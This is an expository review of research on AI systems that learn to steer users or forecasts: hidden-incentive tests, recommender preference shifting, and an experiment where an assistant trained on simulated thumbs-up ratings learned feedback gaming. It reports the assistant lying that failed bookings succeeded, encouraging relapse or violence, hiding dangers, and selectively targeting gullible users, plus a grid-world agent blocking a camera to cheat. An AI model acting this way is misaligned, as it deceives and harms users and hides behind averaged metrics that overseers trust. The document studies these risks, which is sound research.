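To isolate correlation, Krueger and colleagues used Q-learning without an outer layer of selection. With γ = 0, this algorithm records the average reward that has followed each action, called that action's Q-value. It chooses the action with the higher Q-value 90% of the time and chooses at random the other 10%.

If the agent's previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, and the agent would defect. But the agent's own habits determine its previous move. During a period in which it prefers to defect, 95% of its moves are defections, since half of its random choices are too. Defecting then earns −0.45 on average and cooperating −0.95. During a period in which it prefers to cooperate, defecting earns 0.45 and cooperating −0.05. Defecting is better by 1/2 in either period. But the agent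 mostly defects in the period when both moves earn less and mostly cooperates in the period when both earn more, so the two overall averages can end up about equal.

In 3 of 5 runs, the agent settled on cooperating 80–90% of the time. Across 30 runs, including those 5, 10 agents mostly cooperated, with both Q-values near −0.07. The others learned to defect, with Q-values of about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating, close to the figures calculated above. The cooperation persisted when the researchers extended runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000.

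Krueger and colleagues made cooperation more likely, though, by giving each agent an invented memory of a defection that had earned −1/2 and starting it as if it had just cooperated. Without this setup, every agent learned to defect. The experiment shows that correlation can sustain cooperation, but one in three is not a typical failure rate.

Economists have since found similar behaviour between separate learners. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022), pairs of Q-learners cooperated imperfectly and in cycles across a wide range of prisoner's dilemmas. The algorithms had no memory of past play, so retaliation cannot explain the cooperation. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) describes a proof that the effect disappears if the agents choose at random often enough. This fits the correlation mechanism, because random moves weaken the link between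 an agent's present choice and its past ones.

### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues then tried population-based training on a toy news recommender, the simulation that Farquhar, Carey and Everitt later used to test path-specific objectives. At each step a reader of some type arrives, a small neural network predicts which article the reader will click, and the site shows the network's top choice. The simulation's rules then make readers of that type more interested in the article's topic, whatever it is. Those readers also become more loyal in proportion to how much the article interested them, and loyal types visit more often. The recommender can therefore change both readers' interests and the mix of readers who visit.

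The researchers ran 20 trials with selection and 20 without, using matching random seeds and 20 recommenders per trial. In the trials with selection, copies of the most accurate recommenders replaced the least accurate every 10 steps. The researchers measured the change in a reader type's interests by the cosine distance between its initial and current interests, which is 0 if the mix of interests is the same and 1 if the two have nothing in common. They measured the change in the user base by the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is 0 if the mix of readers stays the same and about 2.3 if ten equally common types give way to a single one.

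With selection, the recommenders became accurate sooner, users' interests changed faster and further, and the user base changed faster. After a few hundred steps, one type of user usually made up almost the whole user base.

Accurate recommendations cause some of this drift even without an incentive to steer, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, those trained with selection caused more drift than the others, but at low accuracy they caused less. The researchers interpret this to mean that only fairly strong recommenders can exploit the incentive.

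This evidence is weaker than that from the unit tests. Steering raises accuracy, so two recommenders with equal accuracy may differ in other ways, such as how long they have been training. The pattern also depended on the simulation's settings, and held as long as the reader types started out about equally common and loyalty changed faster than interests.

### Rotating the learners

Krueger and colleagues propose *context swapping* as a remedy. It trains N learners in N copies of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy at each step, so that learner i is in copy (i + t) mod N at step t. When a learner cooperates, the benefit goes to the next learner to enter that copy, and the two compete in selection.

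In the unit tests with swapping, no Q-learner cooperated most of the time, and failures fell almost to the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of 10 with an interval of one step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Swapping did not work on the news site. The copies start with identical readers but diverge as the recommenders change those readers, so each swap gives a recommender an audience with different interests. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt reran the simulation in 2022 with 100 seeds and found that swapping slowed the drift in interests at first but led to more drift by the end. They suggest that the changing audiences slow learning early on but later make the network more accurate, which increases the drift. They also note that each recommender eventually returns to a copy it has already influenced, so swapping weakens the incentive but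 does not remove it.

The unit tests therefore predicted that population-based training would cause problems on the news site, but not that the remedy would fail there.

### From a one-number policy to a large model

A failed unit test shows that a learning method can reward influence its designers thought they had excluded. It gives little evidence of how strong the effect would be in a large model. Krueger and colleagues could train 1,000 copies of an agent with a single parameter, whereas a company choosing between a few versions of a chatbot applies much weaker selection. A large model, however, can discover strategies that a single-parameter policy cannot represent.

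A pass is harder to interpret because it may depend on where the learner started. The Q-learners passed every time from an ordinary start but failed a third of the time from a special one. Language models start with a wide range of habits copied from text. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) also lists ways a model could exploit its influence that these tests do not cover. For example, a model might search for the output that will score best, or it might train only on historical data and then generalise badly once its outputs have consequences.

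The closest experiment on a language model is the test-writing comparison by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues. No person's preferences were involved, so the model was changing only its surroundings. The model trained with the short-sighted method also tried writing easy tests during training, so it did not avoid the trick simply because it never found it. The two methods differed across ten random seeds each. The researchers had told the model to be a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement, and they believe this affected what it explored.

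The same team varied the training horizon in a small grid world. An agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but an agent that blocks the camera's view with one box can push in both and score twice. When trained with a one-step horizon and an overseer's approval, the agent pushed in a single box as intended. With longer horizons, it learned to block the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task, but they still found a horizon at which it did so without cheating.

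In both experiments, the agents that cheated were explicitly rewarded over several steps. The more surprising result from 2020 was that selection could make short-sighted learners act as if they were optimizing for future rewards. No equivalent test on language models seems to have been published. Researchers are also deliberately training agents over longer horizons. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) uses a simulated business in which agents must manage customer retention and supplier reliability. If training rewards an agent for such delayed effects, its incentive to influence customers is explicit, so a test for hidden incentives is irrelevant.

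### Forecasts that change what they predict

Forecasters face a real version of the prediction test. They are usually scored on yes-or-no events with the Brier score, a penalty of (f − y)², where f is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. An honest forecast of an event with probability p has an expected penalty of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a 50% event and 0.09 for a 90% event. If announcing 90% makes a 50% event 90% likely, the forecaster's expected penalty drops by 0.16 even though they have not become better at predicting.

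The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief. This holds only if the forecast doesn't affect the event. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) prove that when it does, standard rules generally fail to reward correct forecasts. A correct forecast may not even exist, for example when a warning about an epidemic prompts the measures that prevent it. Forecasting separately what will happen with and without the measures can make a correct forecast possible, but the usual scores may still not reward it. One of their solutions is to score the forecast by an estimate of how far it is from the distribution of outcomes it caused.

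In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that accurate predictions are always possible under a different definition of accuracy, but that these predictions are often undesirable. High accuracy therefore cannot rule out steering.

Hudson repeats an example in which a manager wants a project to succeed. Option A succeeds 50% of the time and option B 25%. If a forecaster reports both probabilities honestly, the manager chooses A, and the forecaster's expected score under a logarithmic scoring rule is −0.69. If the forecaster claims that A has only a 20% chance, the manager chooses B, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the expected score improves to −0.56.

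Hudson then trained neural networks to advise a simulated decision-maker with eight options. The networks learned to push the choice towards predictable options. They became more accurate about the option chosen but less accurate across all eight, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. Scoring each network relative to its rivals prevented this, because an outcome that is easier to predict helps the rivals just as much. Context swapping relies on a similar idea. But unlike the learners in the 2020 tests, these networks did not have to discover their influence, because Hudson's training procedure calculated directly how each prediction would affect the decision.

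*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained three open language models to forecast real events. Training ran for eight days on about 500 questions a day, such as whether the temperature in Dallas would fall within a certain range. The reward was the negative Brier score, calculated once the outcome was known, and the models' forecasts improved. The models could only search the web and report a probability, so they had no obvious way to affect the outcomes. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replays 1,568 events that have already been resolved. No forecast can change those outcomes, so there is no incentive to influence them during training.

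A model's forecasts may influence events once it is in use, even if they could not during training. Han, Zhang and colleagues report that the forecasting company Mantic trained a model on about 10,000 resolved questions. Mantic's co-founder Toby Shevlane says in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that AI forecasts are probably already having a small effect on markets, because customers use them when trading. Such an effect would be incidental influence as long as the models train only on old questions. It could become learned steering if a company trained or selected models by their accuracy on events that its own customers had influenced. To test for this, the company could withhold a random share of its forecasts from customers and check whether its models score better on the events whose forecasts it released. If that advantage grew with each round of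 training, but did not grow for an otherwise identical model trained only on the withheld forecasts, it would be evidence of learned steering.

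## Can a recommender's effect on preferences be predicted before it is deployed?

Early simulations of recommenders' effects relied on invented rules for how users' preferences change. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) uses a toy news feed with a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. The recommender shows a simulated reader 30 articles, one at a time, and earns a point per click. Showing a partisan reader an article from the other side makes them more likely to click on their own side's articles afterwards. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule loosely on studies of social media users.

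A strongly left-wing reader in this simulation starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on one from either of the other two sources. Thirty left-wing articles would get 12 clicks on average. If each right-wing article multiplied the reader's chance of clicking on a left-wing article by 1.1 (an invented figure), seven right-wing articles would raise that chance from 40% to 75%, the maximum the simulation allows. If the other 23 recommendations were then left-wing articles, the average total would be about 18 clicks.

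A Q-learning agent learned to test which way a reader leaned, then show mostly articles from the opposing side, and spend the second half of the session on articles from the reader's own side. It did the same with partisan readers it had not encountered in training. For centrists, whose preferences it could not change, it recommended what they already liked.

Kasirzadeh and Evans call this *user tampering*. By their definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if the same training would have produced a different policy in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. This is the comparison with a blind twin, though they did not train one and inferred the tampering from the order of the recommendations. A crude alternative, which recommended ten articles at random and then stuck with the most-clicked source, got a similar number of clicks, so total clicks would not have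 revealed the tampering.

The simulation shows that a standard algorithm will exploit polarisation if people polarise in this way. To predict how a recommender will affect a platform's actual users, a company needs to know how those users change.

### Learning from logs how users change

In 2022 Carroll and colleagues proposed learning to predict a recommender's effect on preferences from a platform's logs, which record each *slate* (the set of items on a user's screen) and what the user chose. They represent a user's preferences at step t as a hidden vector u_t and each item as a vector x. They model the user's engagement with an item as the dot product x·u_t, which is high when the two vectors point the same way.

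The logs contain choices but no preferences, so the method needs an assumption about how one produces the other. Carroll and colleagues use the conditional logit model, a standard rule from economics:

$$P(x\mid s_t,u_t)\;\propto\;P(s_t=x)\,e^{\beta\,x\cdot u_t}$$

The first factor is the item's share of the slate s_t. The number β sets how consistently the user picks what they prefer. Suppose a slate holds equal amounts of two items, one that matches the user's preferences exactly (x·u = 1) and one unrelated to them (x·u = 0). The user picks the matching item 73% of the time when β = 1 and 98% of the time when β = 4.

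The prediction then works as follows:

1. A transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, reads a user's past slates and choices and outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. The choice rule converts this into probabilities for each item on the next slate. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the recorded choices.
2. The new recommender, which nobody has deployed, picks a slate for the simulated user.
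3. The network and the choice rule give the probability of each choice, and the program draws one at random.
4. The program adds the slate and the choice to the user's history and goes back to step 2, until it reaches the chosen number of steps.
5. It repeats the whole simulation many times and averages the predicted preferences.

The current recommender may already have changed the preferences of today's users, so Carroll and colleagues trained a second network to estimate a user's original preferences from later choices, and a third to simulate the same user from that starting point under a different recommender. This produces counterfactual rollouts for individual users. But the method recovers only their original preferences, not the rest of their state of mind, such as what they expected to see next, and its estimates were somewhat less accurate.

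### The distance from a natural shift

Carroll and colleagues compare the predicted change with the natural preference shift, which they approximate by making every slate random, and with no shift at all, using the user's initial preferences. The distance between the shift under policy π and either comparison is

$$D=\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[x_t^{\pi}\cdot u_t^{\pi}-x_t^{\pi}\cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\big]$$

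Here x^π is the item the user chose under the tested policy, u^π denotes the user's preferences under that policy, and u^safe denotes the comparison preferences. The formula measures how much less the user would have liked the same items if the recommender had not changed their preferences.

In a two-dimensional example, the first coordinate stands for gardening and the second for politics. With random slates, a reader would have ended up with preferences (1, 0), interested only in gardening. The tested recommender has moved her preferences to (0.6, 0.8), and she picks an article with the same coordinates. Her engagement is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1. With her natural preferences it would have been 0.6, so this step adds 0.4 to the distance. A purely political article, (0, 1), would add 0.8.

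A purely gardening article would add 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, so this measure is not a distance in the geometric sense. It depends on what the recommender shows as well as how far the user's preferences have moved. A recommender could turn a gardener towards politics and still score zero by showing articles that suit the user's old and new tastes equally well. Carroll and colleagues wanted users to end up with items they would also have enjoyed if their preferences had not shifted, and they note that other measures could be used instead.

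The distance can also serve as a penalty in training. Subtracting a weighted distance from each comparison and rearranging gives, for each step, the objective

$$\mathbb{E}\big[x_t^{\pi}\cdot u_t^{\pi}+\nu_1\,x_t^{\pi}\cdot u_0+\nu_2\,x_t^{\pi}\cdot u_t^{\text{rnd}}\big]$$

where u_0 is the user's initial preferences, u^rnd is the preferences under random slates, and ν₁ and ν₂ set the weights. In the experiments all three terms had equal weight. The recommender thus earned reward for each chosen item three times, according to the user's current, original and natural tastes.

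### An experiment with built-in attractors

Real users' preferences can't be observed directly, so Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose true preferences they knew. Items and preferences were points on a circle, and the users' preferences started near 130°. At each step, users tended to adopt preferences that suited the slates they expected to see, and they expected future slates to resemble the current one. Their preferences changed slowly because, when choosing new ones, they gave engagement under their existing preferences a weight of 0.9 and engagement under the new ones a weight of only 0.1.

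The researchers also created two attractors on the circle by varying β around it, with peaks of 1 at 80° and 4 at 270°. Users who choose consistently are easier to please, as the 73% and 98% above illustrate, so a recommender gets more engagement if it can move people to 270°. With random slates, most users drifted to 80°.

The logs contained 10,000 trajectories of 10 steps each, of which 7,500 served for training. The learned model predicted users' next preferences almost as well as exact calculations based on the true rules. Carroll and colleagues then trained recommenders with a one-step horizon (γ = 0) and with a long horizon (γ = 0.99), with and without the penalty. This table gives their scores when both training and scoring used the true rules:

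| Recommender | Engagement | Same items, initial preferences | Same items, natural preferences | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One-step, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender drove users to one region of the circle. Its engagement was 31% higher than with one-step training, and its combined score was 35% lower. Its distance from the natural shift (engagement minus the natural-preferences column) was 8.58, compared with 3.70 for the one-step recommender. The one-step recommender moved users in the same direction, but less strongly, as a by-product of pleasing them at each step.

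The penalised recommenders trained on the combined score, so they could be expected to score best on it, which makes the penalised score of 16.05 less impressive. It came with engagement of 5.28, the lowest of any recommender in the table. The penalised long-horizon recommender also gave users items that fitted their original tastes (6.21) better than their current ones (5.28), which makes its distance from the initial preferences negative. That would serve users worse if their tastes had changed for good reasons.

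### Right ranking, wrong size

A company would not know the true rules, so it would have to score its recommenders with the learned model. Carroll and colleagues checked how far this would mislead it. They also trained two recommenders entirely inside the learned model, as a company might do to avoid experimenting on people. All four in this table had a long horizon:

| Recommender | True combined score | Learned model's estimate |
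|---|---|---|
| No penalty, trained on true users | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Penalty, trained on true users | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| No penalty, trained in the learned model | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Penalty, trained in the learned model | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The learned model ranked the penalised version above the unpenalised one in both pairs, and Carroll and colleagues present this as initial evidence that the method could work without access to anyone's preferences. But the model greatly underestimated how harmful the unpenalised recommenders were.

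For the unpenalised recommender in the first row, the learned model estimated engagement of 5.58 instead of 7.49 and a natural-preferences score of 2.05 instead of −1.09. The estimated distance from the natural shift was therefore 3.53 instead of 8.58, which is lower than the true distance of the one-step recommender. A company that investigated only recommenders with an estimated distance above 4 would not have investigated this one.

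Training the recommenders inside the learned model made the estimates less accurate. The true score of the unpenalised recommender was less than half the estimate. Of the two penalised recommenders, the one trained in the learned model had the higher estimated score but the lower true score. A recommender trained in a simulator can exploit the simulator's errors, and scoring it in the same simulator will not reveal them. Scoring it in a second model fitted to different logs would be a fairer test.

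The model may have done well on natural shifts and badly on harmful ones because the logs held plenty of evidence about random slates but very little about sustained pressure in one direction. For half of the logged users, the recommender had shown an even mix of all content at 80% of steps. About one in nine of those users, more than 500 in total, would have seen only that mix for all ten steps and so had in effect used the random recommender. For the other half, the recommender picked at random from 72 slates, each concentrated on one kind of content. If it picked afresh at every step, almost nobody saw ten slates in a row that leaned the same way.

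### The choice rule and the missing policies

If the choice rule is wrong, the network will infer the wrong preferences from accurate records of choices. For example, a user might pick gardening over politics 73% of the time when the slate has equal amounts of both. With β = 1, these choices imply a preference for gardening alone, at 0° on the circle, but with β = 4 they imply preferences at about 35°, close to an even mix of the two topics. Slates with other items could help distinguish these two cases.

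When Carroll and colleagues used a choice rule with the wrong values of β, the estimates remained close to the best possible, though larger errors in the rule reduced their accuracy more. A wrong rule also predicted held-out choices less well, so a company could compare several rules and keep the one that predicts best. They acknowledge, however, that different beliefs about preferences can imply exactly the same choices, in which case no amount of choice data can show which belief is right.

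Real users may also choose with the recommender in mind. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) ran an experiment in which people used a custom music player with different information about its algorithm and different incentives. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they try to shape their recommendations in everyday life, and some ignore things they like to avoid getting too much of them. A rule that counts every skipped song as a dislike would misjudge these users. It may also stop working when the recommender changes, because people would adapt to the new one.

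A new recommender may also show people things that the old one rarely did. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which a short-video platform boosted videos of celebrities telling users to go to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign, and overall engagement stayed higher for weeks after it ended. Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the ordinary recommender had shown some users too little celebrity content to find out how much they liked it. A model fitted to the earlier logs would have had just as little evidence of that taste. If they are right, the platform discovered a preference that people already had, but a rise in viewing would look much the same if the videos had created it, so it is easy to mistake a discovered preference for a changed one.

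### Would real users have attractors?

Carroll and colleagues chose a set-up in which a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to shift preferences, and they say that not every real setting will have this property. The drop from 9.69 to 6.33 therefore shows what the method can detect, not how much existing platforms change people.

A recommender's incentives depend on how its users' preferences change. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) builds simulated users from effects that psychologists have studied, including mere exposure and hedonic adaptation. Mere exposure is the tendency to like things more after seeing them more often. In research on advertising and audiovisual content, each extra exposure raised liking by an average of 0.2 points on a 7-point scale, but by only 0.03 when the exposure drew attention to the product's unfamiliarity. In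 hedonic adaptation, pleasure fades back towards its usual level. A recommender can gain by repeating a topic if mere exposure is the stronger effect, but may gain more from variety if users tire quickly.

Simulated users can show such effects even when the simulation has no explicit equation for them. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 language-model users browsed a film service that recommended only action and horror. After more than 20 pages, they tended to rate films in those two categories higher. This matches the exposure effect, but the model may have learned about that effect from its training text. *SimUSER* calls for validation on other datasets.

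### A random recommender is still a recommender

In the 2022 simulation, even random slates changed users' preferences, because users formed expectations from what they were shown and adopted preferences partly to suit those expectations. The simulated users also had to pick something from every slate, whereas most people shown a random selection from a large video library would search for something else or close the app. Carroll and colleagues note that adding a "none of these" option would remove the forced choice, but the natural shift would then depend on what people do when they leave.

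Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, approve of penalising the wrong kind of shift but find random slates a poor way to identify it. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but wishes he enjoyed them. He would welcome a recommender that changed his taste, even though it would move him away from his natural path. They conclude that a recommender must learn people's preferences about their own preferences, perhaps by asking before it shows something likely to change them. They admit that a recommender could then try to change those higher-level preferences too.

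Logs from before a site had any recommender come closer to showing how people behave without one. The book site Goodreads introduced algorithmic recommendations in 2011, after four to five years without them. *User and Recommender Behavior Over Time* (2025) found no clear change around that date in the diversity or predictability of what people read. But a before-and-after comparison of aggregate figures could easily miss shifts in individual readers that cancel out, and other things on the site changed over the same years.

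Some platforms have logged random recommendations. KuaiRand, a public dataset from a short-video app, includes videos that the platform inserted into people's feeds at random. *When Category Means Move* (2026) stresses that the platform randomised within each user's recommendations rather than dividing users into separate groups. One filtered version of the data contains 467,919 random insertions and 180,645 ordinary recommendations for the same 12,472 users. The insertions show which videos people click on when the recommender hasn't chosen them. But the same people kept receiving ordinary recommendations, so the data cannot show how their tastes would have developed on an entirely random feed.

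### Fitting the model to Netflix

The closest work on real logs comes from Netflix. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) fits a preference model to 35 days of viewing by about 2 million US users, who could choose from roughly 7,000 titles. Like the 2022 model, it calculates a changing preference vector from each user's history and applies a logit choice rule. It also includes the option of watching nothing and adds a bonus for titles the homepage recommends. Netflix varies its recommendations slightly at random to learn from the results, and the researchers used this variation to separate the effect of recommending a title from the viewer's existing taste for it.

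They also had a randomised experiment on real users, which Carroll and colleagues lacked. Each of eight groups of about a million people saw more titles from one category, such as films or unscripted shows, and fewer from the rest. The researchers measured where viewing shifted when titles became less prominent. The correlation between these measurements and the model's predictions was 0.86.

In simulations of recommenders that Netflix does not run, the model predicted that random recommendations would reduce engagement by 16%, recommending the most popular titles by 12%, and an older personalised method by 4%. The experiment does not fully validate these predictions, because its changes were no larger than those in Netflix's routine tests, and replacing every recommendation with a random one is a far bigger change.

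Zielnicki and colleagues measured engagement and the variety of titles watched, but did not measure how much Netflix changes its users' tastes. Their model could in principle simulate a user's preferences under two recommenders and calculate the 2022 distance. One obstacle is that a person's history can predict their future viewing either because watching a crime series gave them a taste for the genre or because it reflected a taste they already had. The researchers say they are more interested in modelling how preferences evolve than in separating these two explanations, but detecting steering would require separating them.

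Another option is to penalise specific harms instead of distance from a baseline. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) looked for recommenders that trade off clicks against the consumption of harmful content while users' interests respond to what they see. Their policies did better on both than the alternatives they tested. They started from real film data but again assumed the rule by which interests change, so the forecast's accuracy depends on that rule.

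### From feeds to assistants

In their 2024 paper on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues extended the idea to AI systems in general. They describe a person by a family of reward functions, one for each set of values the person might come to hold. In their model, the system's actions can influence which set the person holds next, as in their example of Bob and the conspiracy theories. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) examines how the strength of an assistant's alignment interacts with social ties and a changing environment across whole populations rather than single users.

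Predicting such changes is harder for an assistant than for a recommender. A user of a video site picks from a slate, but a user of an assistant can type anything, so a choice rule has no short list of options to work on. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) describes a conversation with two probability distributions, one for how the model answers a prompt and one for how the user responds to the answer. Together they determine which prompts arise at each turn. People rephrase their requests to get better answers, and use a model less after seeing it make mistakes. Logs from an old assistant therefore contain prompts that its own answers helped to produce, and a new assistant would receive different ones.

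Part of the 2022 method has a counterpart for AI assistants. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a language model predicts how much a person agrees with a statement after a conversation with an assistant. It receives the statement, the person's initial agreement on a scale from 0 to 100, and the whole conversation. In some versions it also receives details such as age, education and personality scores. Because this method needs a finished conversation, developers who wanted to forecast the effect of an assistant that nobody has used yet would also have to simulate what the person would write.

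Simulating a change in preferences is not easy either. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), 391 people rated their views on topics such as universal basic income, read three messages from an online debating forum, and rated their views again. Language models had difficulty reproducing how people's views changed.

Developers can avoid simulating people if they only want to know which replies training would favour. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out replies that could weaken a user's own judgement, for example by making a value judgement for them. They generated several replies to each prompt and kept the one that scored highest with a preference model, a network trained to predict which reply people would prefer. Choosing from more replies imitates stronger training. The preference model sometimes picked a disempowering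 reply when a better one was available, but it did not strongly favour such replies. A test like this can show before release whether training would reward disempowering replies, but not how much a conversation would change someone or what a model would learn from users who respond over many turns.

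## Do language models trained on simulated user feedback learn to steer users?

In 2024 Williams and colleagues tested what an assistant learns from simulated users' feedback. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, talked with users played by language models over repeated rounds. After each round, the researchers retrained it on the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In all four settings they tried, it learned harmful ways to earn a thumbs-up.

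### Four kinds of conversation

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another language model, wrote about 128,000 opening situations for the four settings:

- In *therapy-talk*, a user describes a problem such as gambling or drug use and is tempted to give in to it.
- In *booking-assistance*, a user wants a ticket, a flight, a room or a table. The assistant's booking tool always returns an error, which the user can't see.
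- In *action-advice*, a user is undecided about doing something harmful for the first time, such as skipping an important medicine. The user makes a decision after the assistant's first reply, and the conversation continues.
- In *political-questions*, a user asks for the assistant's opinion in words that give away their own.

A language model then took the user's point of view and rated each reply from 1 to 10. Williams and colleagues averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each, so a reply equally likely to get a 6 or an 8 scored 7. They counted the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, and ignored the rest. They used this method because language models were very bad at following an instruction to give feedback only occasionally.

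The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, makes replies like the thumbs-up examples more likely and those like the thumbs-down examples less likely. Many alternatives need two rated replies to the same message, which companies rarely get from real users. The retrained model then had a new batch of conversations, and the cycle repeated until ratings stopped rising.

A separate copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied the ratings, except in action-advice, where Llama was not realistic enough and GPT-4o-mini replaced it. GPT-4o-mini also judged how often the assistant behaved harmfully before and after training.

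### What earned high ratings

In the first experiments, every user was gameable. Average ratings rose in all four settings:

| Setting | Assistant's replies | Rating before training | Rating after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | 1 | 4.30 | 8.61 |
| Booking-assistance | 2 | 2.91 | 8.28 |
| Action-advice | 2 | 8.35 | 9.50 |
| Political-questions | 1 | 6.76 | 9.62 |

The original model behaved well except in some action-advice cases. Within a few rounds of training it behaved harmfully, and it became more extreme as training went on. In therapy-talk it encouraged users to do what tempted them, including violence and theft, and sometimes gave practical tips. In booking-assistance it claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, carried on as if no error had occurred, or questioned whether the user should go at all. In action-advice it left out the dangers, and far more users chose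 the harmful action. In political-questions it agreed with users however extreme their views.

Some of these habits spread to settings where the model had not been trained. A model trained only on action-advice also lied about bookings, and its average rating in booking-assistance was 7.68, compared with 2.91 for the original model. But training on booking-assistance hardly changed ratings in the other settings. Williams and colleagues found the same rise in harmful behaviour in three Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

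### How much of this is steering?

In therapy-talk and political-questions, the user rates a single reply and the conversation ends. Nothing the user does or believes later can affect the assistant's reward, so the assistant learned something closer to flattery than to steering. Williams and colleagues call the behaviour "feedback gaming" because the older term, "feedback tampering", suggests deeper and more lasting changes to the user.

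Action-advice fits the definition of learned steering better. A language model estimates from the assistant's reply the probability that the user goes ahead, and the simulation uses that probability to draw the decision at random. Users who go ahead report a good experience and tend to rate the next reply higher, so the assistant can earn reward by changing what the user does.

Even there, comparing the model before and after training can't distinguish this route from a more direct one, in which users like an encouraging first reply. To tell them apart, developers could train a blind twin, a second copy of the model for which the user's decision is sampled independently of the assistant's reply, and check whether it still plays down the dangers.

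Booking assistance is a mixed case because only some of the assistant's tactics change what the user wants. Lying about a booking just exploits what the user can't see. Talking someone out of a trip does change what they want, and it helps the assistant avoid the low rating that usually follows news of an error.

### When two users in a hundred are gameable

Many people who ask a therapist for help would rate honest advice above encouragement to relapse. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated therapy-talk with a mixed population in which only 2% of users were gameable. The assistant saw notes about each user, like those a chatbot's memory feature might supply. The notes described gameable users as dependent on the chatbot's advice and the others as making their own decisions.

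The assistant learned to give harmful advice only to the gameable users. Williams and colleagues illustrate this with two versions of a restaurant owner called Mateo, one independent and one dependent, who shouts at his staff and family and wants to stop. The profiles and messages differ only in the lines about Mateo's character. The assistant praised the independent Mateo for facing the problem and offered to look for its causes. It told the dependent Mateo that his staff and family were to blame and that he should shout more.

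The average ratings in therapy-talk show the same split:

| Model | Rating from gameable users | Rating from other users |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.30 | 6.79 |
| Trained on gameable users only | 8.61 | 1.42 |
| Trained on 2% gameable users | 6.50 | 7.14 |

The model trained only on gameable users was harmful to everyone, and the other users gave it very low ratings. The model trained on the mixed population pleased both groups more than the original did, although it was less successful with gameable users than the model trained on them alone. For a population with 2% gameable users, its average rating works out to 7.13, up from 6.74. Gameable users account for only 0.04 of that 0.39 rise, and a company watching the average would see an assistant that had improved for almost everyone.

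These figures also show why the assistant needs a cue that a user is gameable. Compared with the original model, the indiscriminately harmful model on average gains 4.31 points with gameable users and loses 5.37 with other users. Encouragement therefore produces a net gain only if the chance that a user is gameable exceeds 5.37/(4.31 + 5.37), or about 55%. If 2% of users are gameable, the cue must be about 60 times as common among them as among other users.

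A strong cue need not relate to gullibility. In follow-up tests where half the users were gameable, Williams and colleagues replaced the character descriptions with a favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The assistant learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had with the descriptions. They suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the assistant more careful at first.

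In another follow-up, both groups of users started with identical messages, so the assistant could tell them apart only by how they responded. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with other users. Such imperfect targeting can be worthwhile for the assistant when half the users are gameable, but if only 2% were, such weak evidence would rarely justify the risk.

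### How many conversations would a tester need?

If 2% of users are gameable, the probability that n randomly chosen users include none of them is 0.98ⁿ. This first falls below 5% at n = 149, so a tester needs that many users for a 95% chance of including at least one. If a reader recognised harmful replies to gameable users only half the time, the tester would need 299 users for a 95% chance of noticing the problem.

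Comparing group averages is much harder. Suppose training changes gameable users by one standard deviation on some outcome, such as how strongly they intend to quit smoking, and leaves everyone else unchanged. The average over all users then moves by only 0.02 standard deviations. For a standard comparison of two equal groups, the number of independent runs needed in each arm is

$$n=\frac{2\,(z_{0.975}+z_{0.80})^2}{\delta^2}\approx\frac{15.7}{\delta^2}$$

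Here δ is the difference between the arms in standard deviations. The z values (1.96 and 0.84) give a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With δ = 0.02, each arm needs nearly 40,000 runs. If the tester compares only gameable users, δ is 1 and about 16 runs per arm are enough.

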